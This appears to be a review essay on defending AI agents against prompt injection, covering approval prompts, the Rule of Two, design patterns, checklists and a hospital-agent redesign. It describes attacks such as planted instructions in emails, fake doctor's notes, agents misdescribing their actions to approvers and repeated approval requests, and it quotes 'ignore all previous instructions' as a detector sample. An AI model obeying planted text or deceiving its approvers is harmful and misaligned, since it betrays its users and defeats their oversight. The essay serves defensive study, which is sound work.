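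Some of these approvals may have been sensible. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. But some participants approved actions they had earlier said they would never allow. In the group with rules, this happened in 24 of the 56 cases in which the agent asked about such an action.

The study used one simulated day with no real money or data at risk, and its four categories were broad. Participants might have found it easier to commit to a rule that allowed payments to one known shop than to a rule about all spending. Yan also recruited some participants directly into the group with rules after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

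### What happens when an attacker keeps asking

Yan's agent proposed each action once, but an agent under an attacker's control could keep asking until someone approved. Even a reviewer who refused 90% of harmful requests would have only a 12% chance of refusing 20 in a row.

In November 2026, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated a reviewer who also gets tired. The chance of refusing a harmful request is

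h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93^k,

where L is the average number of legitimate approval requests per task and k is the number of earlier attempts and requests. With L at 0.6, the reviewer refuses the first harmful request 74% of the time. After ten earlier requests, the chance is 36%.

The simulated attacker fully controlled the model and tried every attack available. With only a person to stop it, it eventually got approval for a severe action, such as changing an industrial control setting, in every run. The researchers then added a cap, after which the software refused all further requests in that run:

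| Requests allowed | Runs with a severe action | Legitimate tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No cap | 100% | 99.5% |

Fixed rules on tool calls worked much better, preventing every severe action without any human review. The attacker still achieved a lesser goal in 23.1% of runs, for example by putting a false statement in a report that the agent was allowed to write. This fell to 8.7% when a person also reviewed changes made after the agent had read untrusted text. Human review therefore helped with content that the rules could not assess, but it could not replace the rules.

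The simulated reviewer was far better than Anthropic's testers at refusing an attacker's requests. At a refusal rate of 17%, an attacker would succeed about 83% of the time with a single request, so a cap on requests would give little protection. Aljumaily and colleagues chose the reviewer's behaviour and did not test it on people. The percentages in the table depend on their exact formula, but the reviewer's vulnerability to repeated requests does not.

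### Measuring how much an agent can do alone

Fixed rules can also reduce the number of approvals an agent needs. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, define autonomy as the share of consequential actions that an agent can take without human approval while staying secure:

autonomy = consequential actions needing no approval / all consequential actions.

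If an agent sends ten messages and the rules clear seven of them, its autonomy is 70% and a person has to consider three. In their experiments, Kolluri and colleagues report two related measures. One is the total number of approvals in the tasks that the agent completes. The other is the completion rate with at most k approvals per task:

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals / all tasks.

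TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes alone. The researchers compared four designs on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini. Three label data by how trusted and how private it is, much as APPA does, and ask a person only when an action would break a rule about those labels.

| Design | Approvals in completed tasks | Completed with no approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask about every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
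| Ask only when a label rule fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text from the main model | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, which also tells the model the rules so that it can plan around them | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia can also prompt the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, one approval of the email replaces ten later prompts. But if the user overlooks a planted instruction in the email, the agent may treat that instruction as trusted for the rest of the task.

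An autonomy score is meaningful only alongside a measure of security, because an agent with all approvals switched off also completes every action without asking. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop every harmful action shown to them, which the experiments with people don't support. Their label rules are designed to stop prompt injection, but an agent that misunderstands a trusted request can still do the wrong thing without breaking a rule. A developer may therefore need to keep some approvals to catch such mistakes.

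### What a better prompt shows

The remaining prompts might work better if they described the action accurately. In some designs, the agent writes the description, so a hijacked agent can leave out the harmful part. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives the example of an agent that emails a report to the user's boss and secretly copies it to an attacker, but mentions only the boss in its description.

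In their alternative, software that the agent cannot change builds the approval prompt from the exact tool call. The prompt lists both recipients and puts the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted. After approval, the system runs only the stored call, so the agent can't substitute another. Of the eight agent frameworks where the researchers could test for this protection, four lacked it, so an action could be changed after approval.

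Fifteen language models acted as approvers in a test of the prompts. In the email example, all 15 approved the request when shown the agent's description but refused it when shown the accurate prompt. Across the attacks, accurate prompts raised the average catch rate from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the results don't show how often a person would notice the second recipient. Repeated requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver.

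Even an exact description of an action can leave out the problem if the harm comes from earlier steps. Suppose a user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv, then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, file name and recipient all look fine. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) designed a prompt that repeats the user's restriction and states that the file comes from the full invoices.

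They did test their prompts on people. Eighty volunteers, 20 per design, each judged six harmful and six legitimate requests:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact call, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
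| The same facts, with the overall consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information was associated with fewer harmful approvals, but also with longer reviews and slightly more needless refusals. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, stating the consequence lowered harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

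Half of the requests in this study were harmful, so the volunteers, like the players of the approval game, had good reason to read carefully. Even so, those with the best prompt approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

The software that produced the consequence statements could also block actions by itself. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When Hossain and colleagues used it to block one agent's actions, the share of runs with a harmful effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

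## Design checklists and the evidence for their items

Most developers are more likely to follow a published checklist than to run experiments like these before they build an agent. These checklists combine limits on data, tools and unsupervised action in one design. Experiments support several of the items when each is used alone. There is far less evidence on whole checklists, and no published study seems to have shown that following one helps engineers build safer agents.

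### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. The agent can read private data, it takes in text that an attacker might control, and it can send information to the outside. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, because the attacker needs data to steal, a way to give the agent instructions, and a way to get the data out.

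A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is a GitHub server for the Model Context Protocol that could read issue reports that anyone can file, read private code, and propose code changes that exposed what it had read. The third property is easy to overlook because an agent can leak data just by loading an image or showing the user a link, if the web address contains the data.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this weakness, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the data left by. No vendor can close that route for a user who installs an email tool from one company and a web tool from another.

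### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only the theft of data, but a hijacked agent can also delete files or make payments. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers these actions too. It concerns three properties:

- The agent processes untrusted input.
- The agent has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- The agent can change something or communicate externally.

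Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with an empty context, a person must approve its actions or the developer must have another reliable way to check them. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an assistant that summarises new email, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties. An attacker sends a spam email with a hidden instruction to collect private messages from the inbox and forward them. Removing any one property stops the attack:

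| What Email-Bot keeps | What the developer removes | Why the attack fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private data and the power to act | Untrusted input: it reads email only from trusted senders, such as close friends | The spam never reaches the model |
| Untrusted input and the power to act | Private data: it runs in a test environment without sensitive data or systems | The agent has nothing of value to steal or damage |
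| Untrusted input and private data | Free communication: it writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The agent can't send the messages to the attacker by itself |

The first version can't summarise an email from a new customer, and a friend could still forward a message containing an injection. The second is little use as an email assistant. The third keeps most of Email-Bot's functions, but its two forms probably differ greatly in strength. Code can enforce a fixed list of recipients, much like the payment rule in the NOMOS study. A person checking drafts may do much worse, given that Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

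Meta applies the rule to three other hypothetical agents. A travel assistant reads the web and knows the customer's details, so it asks before every booking or payment and can't visit web addresses it constructed itself. A research assistant browses freely and fills in forms, so it uses a sandboxed browser with none of the user's logins. A coding agent can change production systems with few human approvals, but a filter checks who wrote each piece of data before the agent reads it.

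An agent may also move from one pair to another during a session. For example, it could browse the web first and open internal systems later, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate at that point. The loss has to be permanent because the web text stays in the agent's context.

### Objections to the rule and its limits

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers access to any sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without it can act only where nothing important to its user's security is at stake, such as inside a tight sandbox. Meta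 then changed the label to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but a developer still has to decide which systems are sensitive, and for whom. Meta's research assistant can fill in forms on any website. An attacker who hijacked it couldn't make it leak the user's email, but could make it send spam or false reports to strangers.

Meta warns that the Rule of Two isn't enough to prevent an agent's mistakes, excessive privileges, spam, or the less severe effects of an injection, such as false statements in an answer. It also says that a design can follow the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule is meant to supplement least privilege. An agent that reads only trusted data can still wreck a production database by misunderstanding a request, and the rule would let it run without approval.

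Meta reports no test of the rule, and no one else appears to have published one. A useful test would run Email-Bot with all three properties, and each of the restricted versions, on the same tasks and injections, then count stolen messages and completed tasks. It would also need real people as the approvers in the version with human approval.

For now, the main argument for the rule is that other defences have failed. Willison cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks. Earlier evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, their success rate exceeded 90% against most of the defences. Prompt Guard, a filter that Meta recommends alongside the rule, let through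 26% of fixed attacks and 94% of adaptive ones. Human attackers in a competition with a $20,000 prize fund defeated every defence.

Those 12 defences relied on prompting, training or detecting attacks, and none took away an agent's data or tools. The result is a good reason not to depend on such defences, but it isn't evidence that the Rule of Two works.

### Six design patterns

A developer who follows the Rule of Two still has to work out how to build the agent. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose six designs based on one principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action. Each pattern gives up some of the agent's flexibility:

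- Action selector: the model turns a request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results, so it can't react to them.
- Plan, then execute: the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, so it can't change the plan when it learns something new.
- Map-reduce: a separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, so the agent loses most of what the document says.
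- Dual LLM: one model has tools but never reads untrusted text, while a second reads the text but has no tools, so the first has to plan without knowing what the text says.
- Code, then execute: the model writes a program that calls the tools and handles the untrusted data, so it must anticipate every step of the task.
- Context minimisation: the system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer, so the answer may ignore details that the user mentioned.

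Most of the patterns protect the choice of actions better than the content of those actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to their boss. With a fixed plan, an injection in the calendar can't change the recipient or add a second email, but it can still rewrite the schedule that the boss receives.

Map-reduce limits the CV-screening attack described at the start. The system gives each CV to a separate model, which either scores the candidate or fills in fixed fields such as years of experience. Ordinary code then ranks the results. A CV with a hidden instruction can still improve its own ranking, as a CV with false claims could, but it can't discredit the other candidates.

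Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the dual-LLM pattern the safest option for a coding agent. One model reads outside documentation and reduces it to a strictly formatted description of the available functions, perhaps with names of at most 30 characters. An injection would be unlikely to survive this conversion, but the coding agent would lose the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

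The paper supports its patterns with ten worked examples, not experiments. Later tests of similar designs give some idea of how much the patterns limit what agents can do. In the leakage study by Sharma and colleagues, CaMeL, which follows the code-then-execute pattern, blocked most of the unnecessary authority, but the agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks. Fixed plans suit the tasks in *AgentDyn* particularly poorly, because all of them require the agent to change its plan.

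Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also give five practices that they think every agent should follow as far as possible:

- Run actions in a sandbox with the fewest permissions they need. For example, replace the shell's "find" command, which can run code, with a tool that only searches.
- Make the model read or write data in a strict format where possible.
- Give the agent no more access than its user has, and preferably less.
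- Ask the user to confirm sensitive actions, but not so often that they stop reading.
- Show which data or reasoning led to a result, though users may ignore this too.

They mainly recommend building agents for specific applications and combining several patterns. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees as long as the agents and their defences depend on current language models.

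### What OWASP and governments recommend

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes widely used lists of software risks. The third edition of its list for applications built on language models came out on 4 August 2026. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, as in the two earlier editions, although relatively few incidents have been recorded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Poor detection may partly explain the low number, because a hijacked agent can finish the user's task and leave no obvious sign of the attack.

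"Excessive agency", giving an agent more power than it should have, now ranks third on the list. In its announcement of the list and a new Agent Control Standard, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) quotes Michael Bargury, whose security company Zenity supports the project. He says that expert opinion and incident records match most closely on this risk, and advises companies to limit what a fooled agent can reach.

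OWASP has a separate list for agents. It introduces the principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks, as TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, matched attacks on a medical agent to entries on both OWASP lists. Several entries on the agent list correspond to the three settings, as do the measures that TechRepublic reports:

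| Setting | Risks on OWASP's agent list | Recommended measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Memory and context poisoning | Strict input validation |
| Tools | Tool misuse; abuse of identity and privileges | Least privilege |
| Oversight | Exploitation of people's trust in agents | Human oversight |

The last row shows that people reviewing an agent's work may trust the agent too much to notice its errors. A checklist that only requires human approval doesn't address this, but it might if it also specified what the reviewer sees and how often.

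On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance written with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to anticipate what could go wrong, assess how it would affect their operations, and monitor their agents continuously. It also advises them to consider other solutions before using an agent for a repetitive task, including dropping the task if it has little value, which would remove the agent's risk entirely.

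The law firm Reed Smith notes that the guidance focuses on systems of several agents, each with its own model, inputs, tools, permissions, outside data sources and memory. A company using such a system has to set limits for every agent. Most experiments in the earlier sections tested a single agent, so they may miss problems that arise when one agent passes false information or authority to another.

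### The evidence for each item

Six items come up repeatedly in these checklists under various names. The table gives the most direct evidence for each from the earlier sections:

| Item | Best evidence | Attack or mistake tested | Utility cost | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted sources | No direct test; a defence by Wei and colleagues cut attack success from 73% to 10% | Five poisoned documents per question | None on clean documents | Nobody planted the same text in a curated corpus and on the open web |
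| Minimal tools | AgentDojo's tool filter cut attack success from 45.7% to 6.5% in Shavit's comparison | Prompt injection | None there; most tasks lost in *AgentDyn* | The agent used a 2024 model |
| Enforced rules | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao cut attack success from 33.2% to 0%; Hong and colleagues blocked every call that broke a coded rule | Injection in the first study; mistakes and dishonest users in the second | 7.2 points in the first study; none in the second | No attacks designed against the rules, and some policies need judgement |
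| Sandbox | Jing cut attack success from 30.8% to 7.7% | A hostile agent with disguised commands | 11.1% of legitimate tasks refused | Real sandboxes differ and can have unexpected gaps |
| Human approval | Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands | Dangerous commands shown in approval prompts | Not reported | Nobody tested developers with their own files at risk |
| Logging | No experiment measured its effect on harm | None | Not measured | Whether anyone reads the logs in time to act |

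The table's rows come from different models, tasks and attacks, so the percentages can't be used to rank the items. Minimal tools, enforced rules and sandboxes all limit what the agent can do regardless of what it has read, and each has been tested in at least one experiment that compared results with and without it. The evidence for trusted sources is indirect. There is enough evidence on human approval to show that it often fails.

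Most security checklists rightly include logging, because investigators need to know what an agent did. But a log can't reverse a payment that has already gone through. To show that logging reduces harm, an experiment would have to measure how often people notice problems in the log and how much damage they can still prevent.

### A healthcare workflow rebuilt from a checklist

In the most detailed test of a whole checklist, Kearns used a framework from the research firm Gartner, called AI Trust, Risk and Security Management (TRiSM), to rebuild an agent that writes hospital reports. The framework's five principles (governance, trustworthiness, fairness, reliability and data protection) are broad, so Kearns had to decide which technical controls would put each into practice.

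In the original design, one agent had every tool. The application built the agent's prompts from data held on the user's computer, where a logged-in user could change them before they reached the server. The agent also used the same conversation for every request, so an injection by one user could bring up another patient's report.

The redesign divided the work between four agents. One chose the steps, one looked up the patient, one compared X-rays and one wrote the report. Kearns made several other changes at the same time:

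- The server built the prompts, where users couldn't alter them.
- Each agent received only the data it needed and started every request with an empty conversation.
- A policy file listed the tools each agent could call, and the software blocked all others.
- A detector looked for injections in the report request before any agent saw it.
- Another check examined the agents' outputs for unauthorised tool calls.

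Kearns wrote 20 attacks for each of three routes and ran them on five small, inexpensive models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, using invented patients. Attacks planted in the X-ray database succeeded 31% of the time with the original design and 10% with the new one. For attacks in the free text of a patient's record, the rate fell from 42% to 25%. Altering the prompt on the user's computer worked 59% of the time with the original design, and the new design removed that route.

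Grouping the first two routes by the attacker's goal shows where the redesign helped:

| Attacker's goal | Attempts per design | Successes, original design | Successes, redesign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change the Covid-19 result through the X-ray database | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| Change the Covid-19 result through the patient's record | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| Reveal patient data or hidden instructions | 70 | 9 | 3 |
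| Make the agent misuse a tool | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace the report with other text | 25 | 10 | 0 |

The redesign stopped nearly all the attacks that needed something outside the task, such as a forbidden tool or another patient's record. Seven attacks revealed patient data in the original design, and none did in the redesign. But an attack needs no extra authority to change a diagnosis, because the agent's job is to write a diagnosis in the report. Of the 35 attacks that still worked, 32 changed the Covid-19 result or its stated probability.

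The most persistent attacks imitated medical authority. Two fake doctor's notes with instructions to report a specific probability succeeded against every model with both designs. A false note in the X-ray database, which said that a radiologist had overridden the result and included an invented ticket number, succeeded against four of the five models even after the redesign. A doctor reading the finished report would have little reason to suspect that any of these attacks had changed it.

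Kearns suggests that ordinary code should copy the X-ray software's results into the report after the model has finished writing. Planted text then couldn't change those results, and a second check could flag a written diagnosis that contradicts them. This is a sensible use of an enforced rule, but Kearns hasn't tested it.

#### What the test shows about single items

Kearns changed everything at once, so the test can't show how much each item contributed, but the logs give some evidence. Forty-three attacks succeeded only with the original design, and five succeeded only with the new one. In six of the 43 cases, the policy file blocked a forbidden tool call that the model had tried to make, so the file clearly mattered.

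The injection detector accounts for at most another six. It gives each request a risk score:

risk = 0.65 × similarity + 0.35 × anomaly + keywords.

The similarity score measures how closely the text matches 55 known injection phrases, and the anomaly score measures how much it differs from normal requests. Suspicious keywords can add as much as 0.6. The system caps the total at 1 and rejects a request that scores 0.70 or more. It rejected two of the 20 attacks in patient records, including one that said "ignore all previous instructions", but the fake doctor's notes looked enough like normal clinical text to pass. The detector didn't check text from the X-ray database.

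That leaves 31 cases that Kearns can't attribute to any one control. The separate agents, the smaller amounts of data, the output check and normal variation between runs could all have contributed. A single agent with server-built prompts and a strict tool list might have done nearly as well, and Kearns names testing this as the next step.

The new design also raised the share of reports without errors from 72.5% to 86.5%, though reports typically took 5 to 72 seconds longer. For four of the five models, the cost per report changed by between −6% and +20%. The cheapest model, GPT-4.1-nano, cost 51% more on Covid-19 reports.

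The benefit may be smaller elsewhere for several reasons. The original design had unusually serious flaws, so a reasonably secure application would have less to gain. Nobody tuned attacks to the finished defences, and Kearns alone scored the results, knowing which design had produced each one. The grouping by goal also came after the results were known. None of the new controls required a person to approve anything, so the test provides no evidence on that item.

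*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests another combination, based partly on Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. In its AgentSandbox design, a permanent agent keeps the user's personal details, and a temporary agent deals with outside services. A filter gives the temporary agent only the details it needs for the task, fixed rules check its messages, and the system deletes the temporary agent when the task ends. If a flight-search service returns an instruction to pay an attacker $500, the temporary agent may read it, but the instruction can't remain in the permanent agent. Zhang and colleagues report that the design greatly reduced privacy risks while the agent remained useful.

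### Do checklists help engineers?

Kearns showed that one developer could use a framework to improve one application, but a good developer might have made the same changes without it. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (Huang, Ru and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a control works from whether a checklist helps people choose the right controls.

The researchers studied the first question using three small systems that update business records, share files between agents and publish maps. Each system faced 12 situations, most of them with a deliberate fault such as a wrong record number or a crash halfway through an update. They added two groups of controls, separately and together. Information checks confirm that the system has the right record, file or map. Execution controls keep steps in order, handle retries and prevent the same update from being applied twice.

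The table shows how many of the 12 situations each system handled correctly, including justified refusals, and how many it wrongly reported as successful:

| System | No added controls | Information checks | Execution controls | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business records | 2 correct, 8 false | 6 correct, 6 false | 6 correct, 4 false | 11 correct, 1 false |
| Shared files | 2 correct, 5 false | 6 correct, 2 false | 7 correct, 5 false | 11 correct, 1 false |
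| Maps | 1 correct, 8 false | 4 correct, 1 false | 2 correct, 10 false | 11 correct, 1 false |

The controls worked much better together than alone. In the map system, execution controls used alone raised the number of false successes from eight to ten, because they got the system past a publishing error but nothing then checked whether the published map was usable. A checklist that presents its items as independent could lead a developer to add retries without the check that makes them safe.

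All three complete systems still failed when the trusted information was wrong. For example, one system updated the wrong customer's record because its authoritative source listed that customer. The controls also increased the number of operations when there was no fault, from two to five for business records and from one to three for maps.

These results are about controls in software. The experiment used no language model, and the researchers chose faults that the controls should be able to handle. The tests included unauthorised updates but mostly covered accidents, and none covered prompt injection.

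Huang and colleagues haven't tested whether their selection method helps engineers, but they describe a trial that would test it. One group would get an ordinary engineering checklist, another a plain catalogue of the patterns, and a third the same catalogue with the selection method. All the groups would have the same task, preparation time and budget. Reviewers would judge the finished systems without knowing who built them, and nobody would earn points for naming a pattern. A first trial might have 24 engineers, enough to plan a larger study but probably too few to settle the question.

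It isn't obvious whether a security checklist would help developers. In a 2001 experiment with professional engineers, Prechelt and colleagues compared traditional software design patterns with simpler solutions. Huang and colleagues note that the patterns helped with some maintenance tasks and hindered others. A checklist could similarly remind one inexperienced developer to use a sandbox and lead another to add controls that the task doesn't need.

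### Why there is so little evidence

Researchers can test whether an agent follows a rule only if someone has written the rule down. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 tests and found that 85% included no verifiable requirement. Even among the 25 tests of agents with a narrow job, only five had verifiable rules for the whole agent.

Unstated rules can also conflict. Hong and colleagues found a test of a sales assistant in which one task required the agent to refuse to say whether a customer was worth pursuing, because answering would violate privacy. Another task in the same test included almost the same question but required an answer. Privacy rules also differ between tests. One requires an agent to ask permission every time it shares private information, while another requires it to judge whether sharing is appropriate. An agent that improves on one of these tests could do worse on the other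 without becoming any more or less safe.

Agents that do security work look for vulnerabilities, test defences by attacking them and investigate break-ins, so they often have powerful tools. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on these agents from January 2023 to March 2026. They conclude that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with limited authority or behaviour that others can audit. They also warn that success at a task doesn't show whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope. For example, a study that measured only an agent's findings could count a run as a success even if the agent scanned a server it had no permission to touch to find the vulnerability.

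Many experiments also have less data than they seem to. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) warns against treating repeated runs of one attack as separate tests. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, repeating a request a hundred times adds no information. If the output varies, the repeated runs show how reliably that one attack works, but not how many different attacks would work.

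Kearns's 100 attempts per route come from 20 attacks on five models. When Kearns counted each attack once, the redesign still did better. In the X-ray database, 13 attacks worked on fewer models after the redesign and one worked on more (p = 0.002). For patient records, ten attacks worked on fewer models and two on more, but the evidence was weaker than when every attempt was counted, as the p-value rose from 0.0009 to 0.039. Huang and colleagues ran their systems 2,160 times but based their results on the 36 different situations, because small changes to the inputs never altered an outcome.
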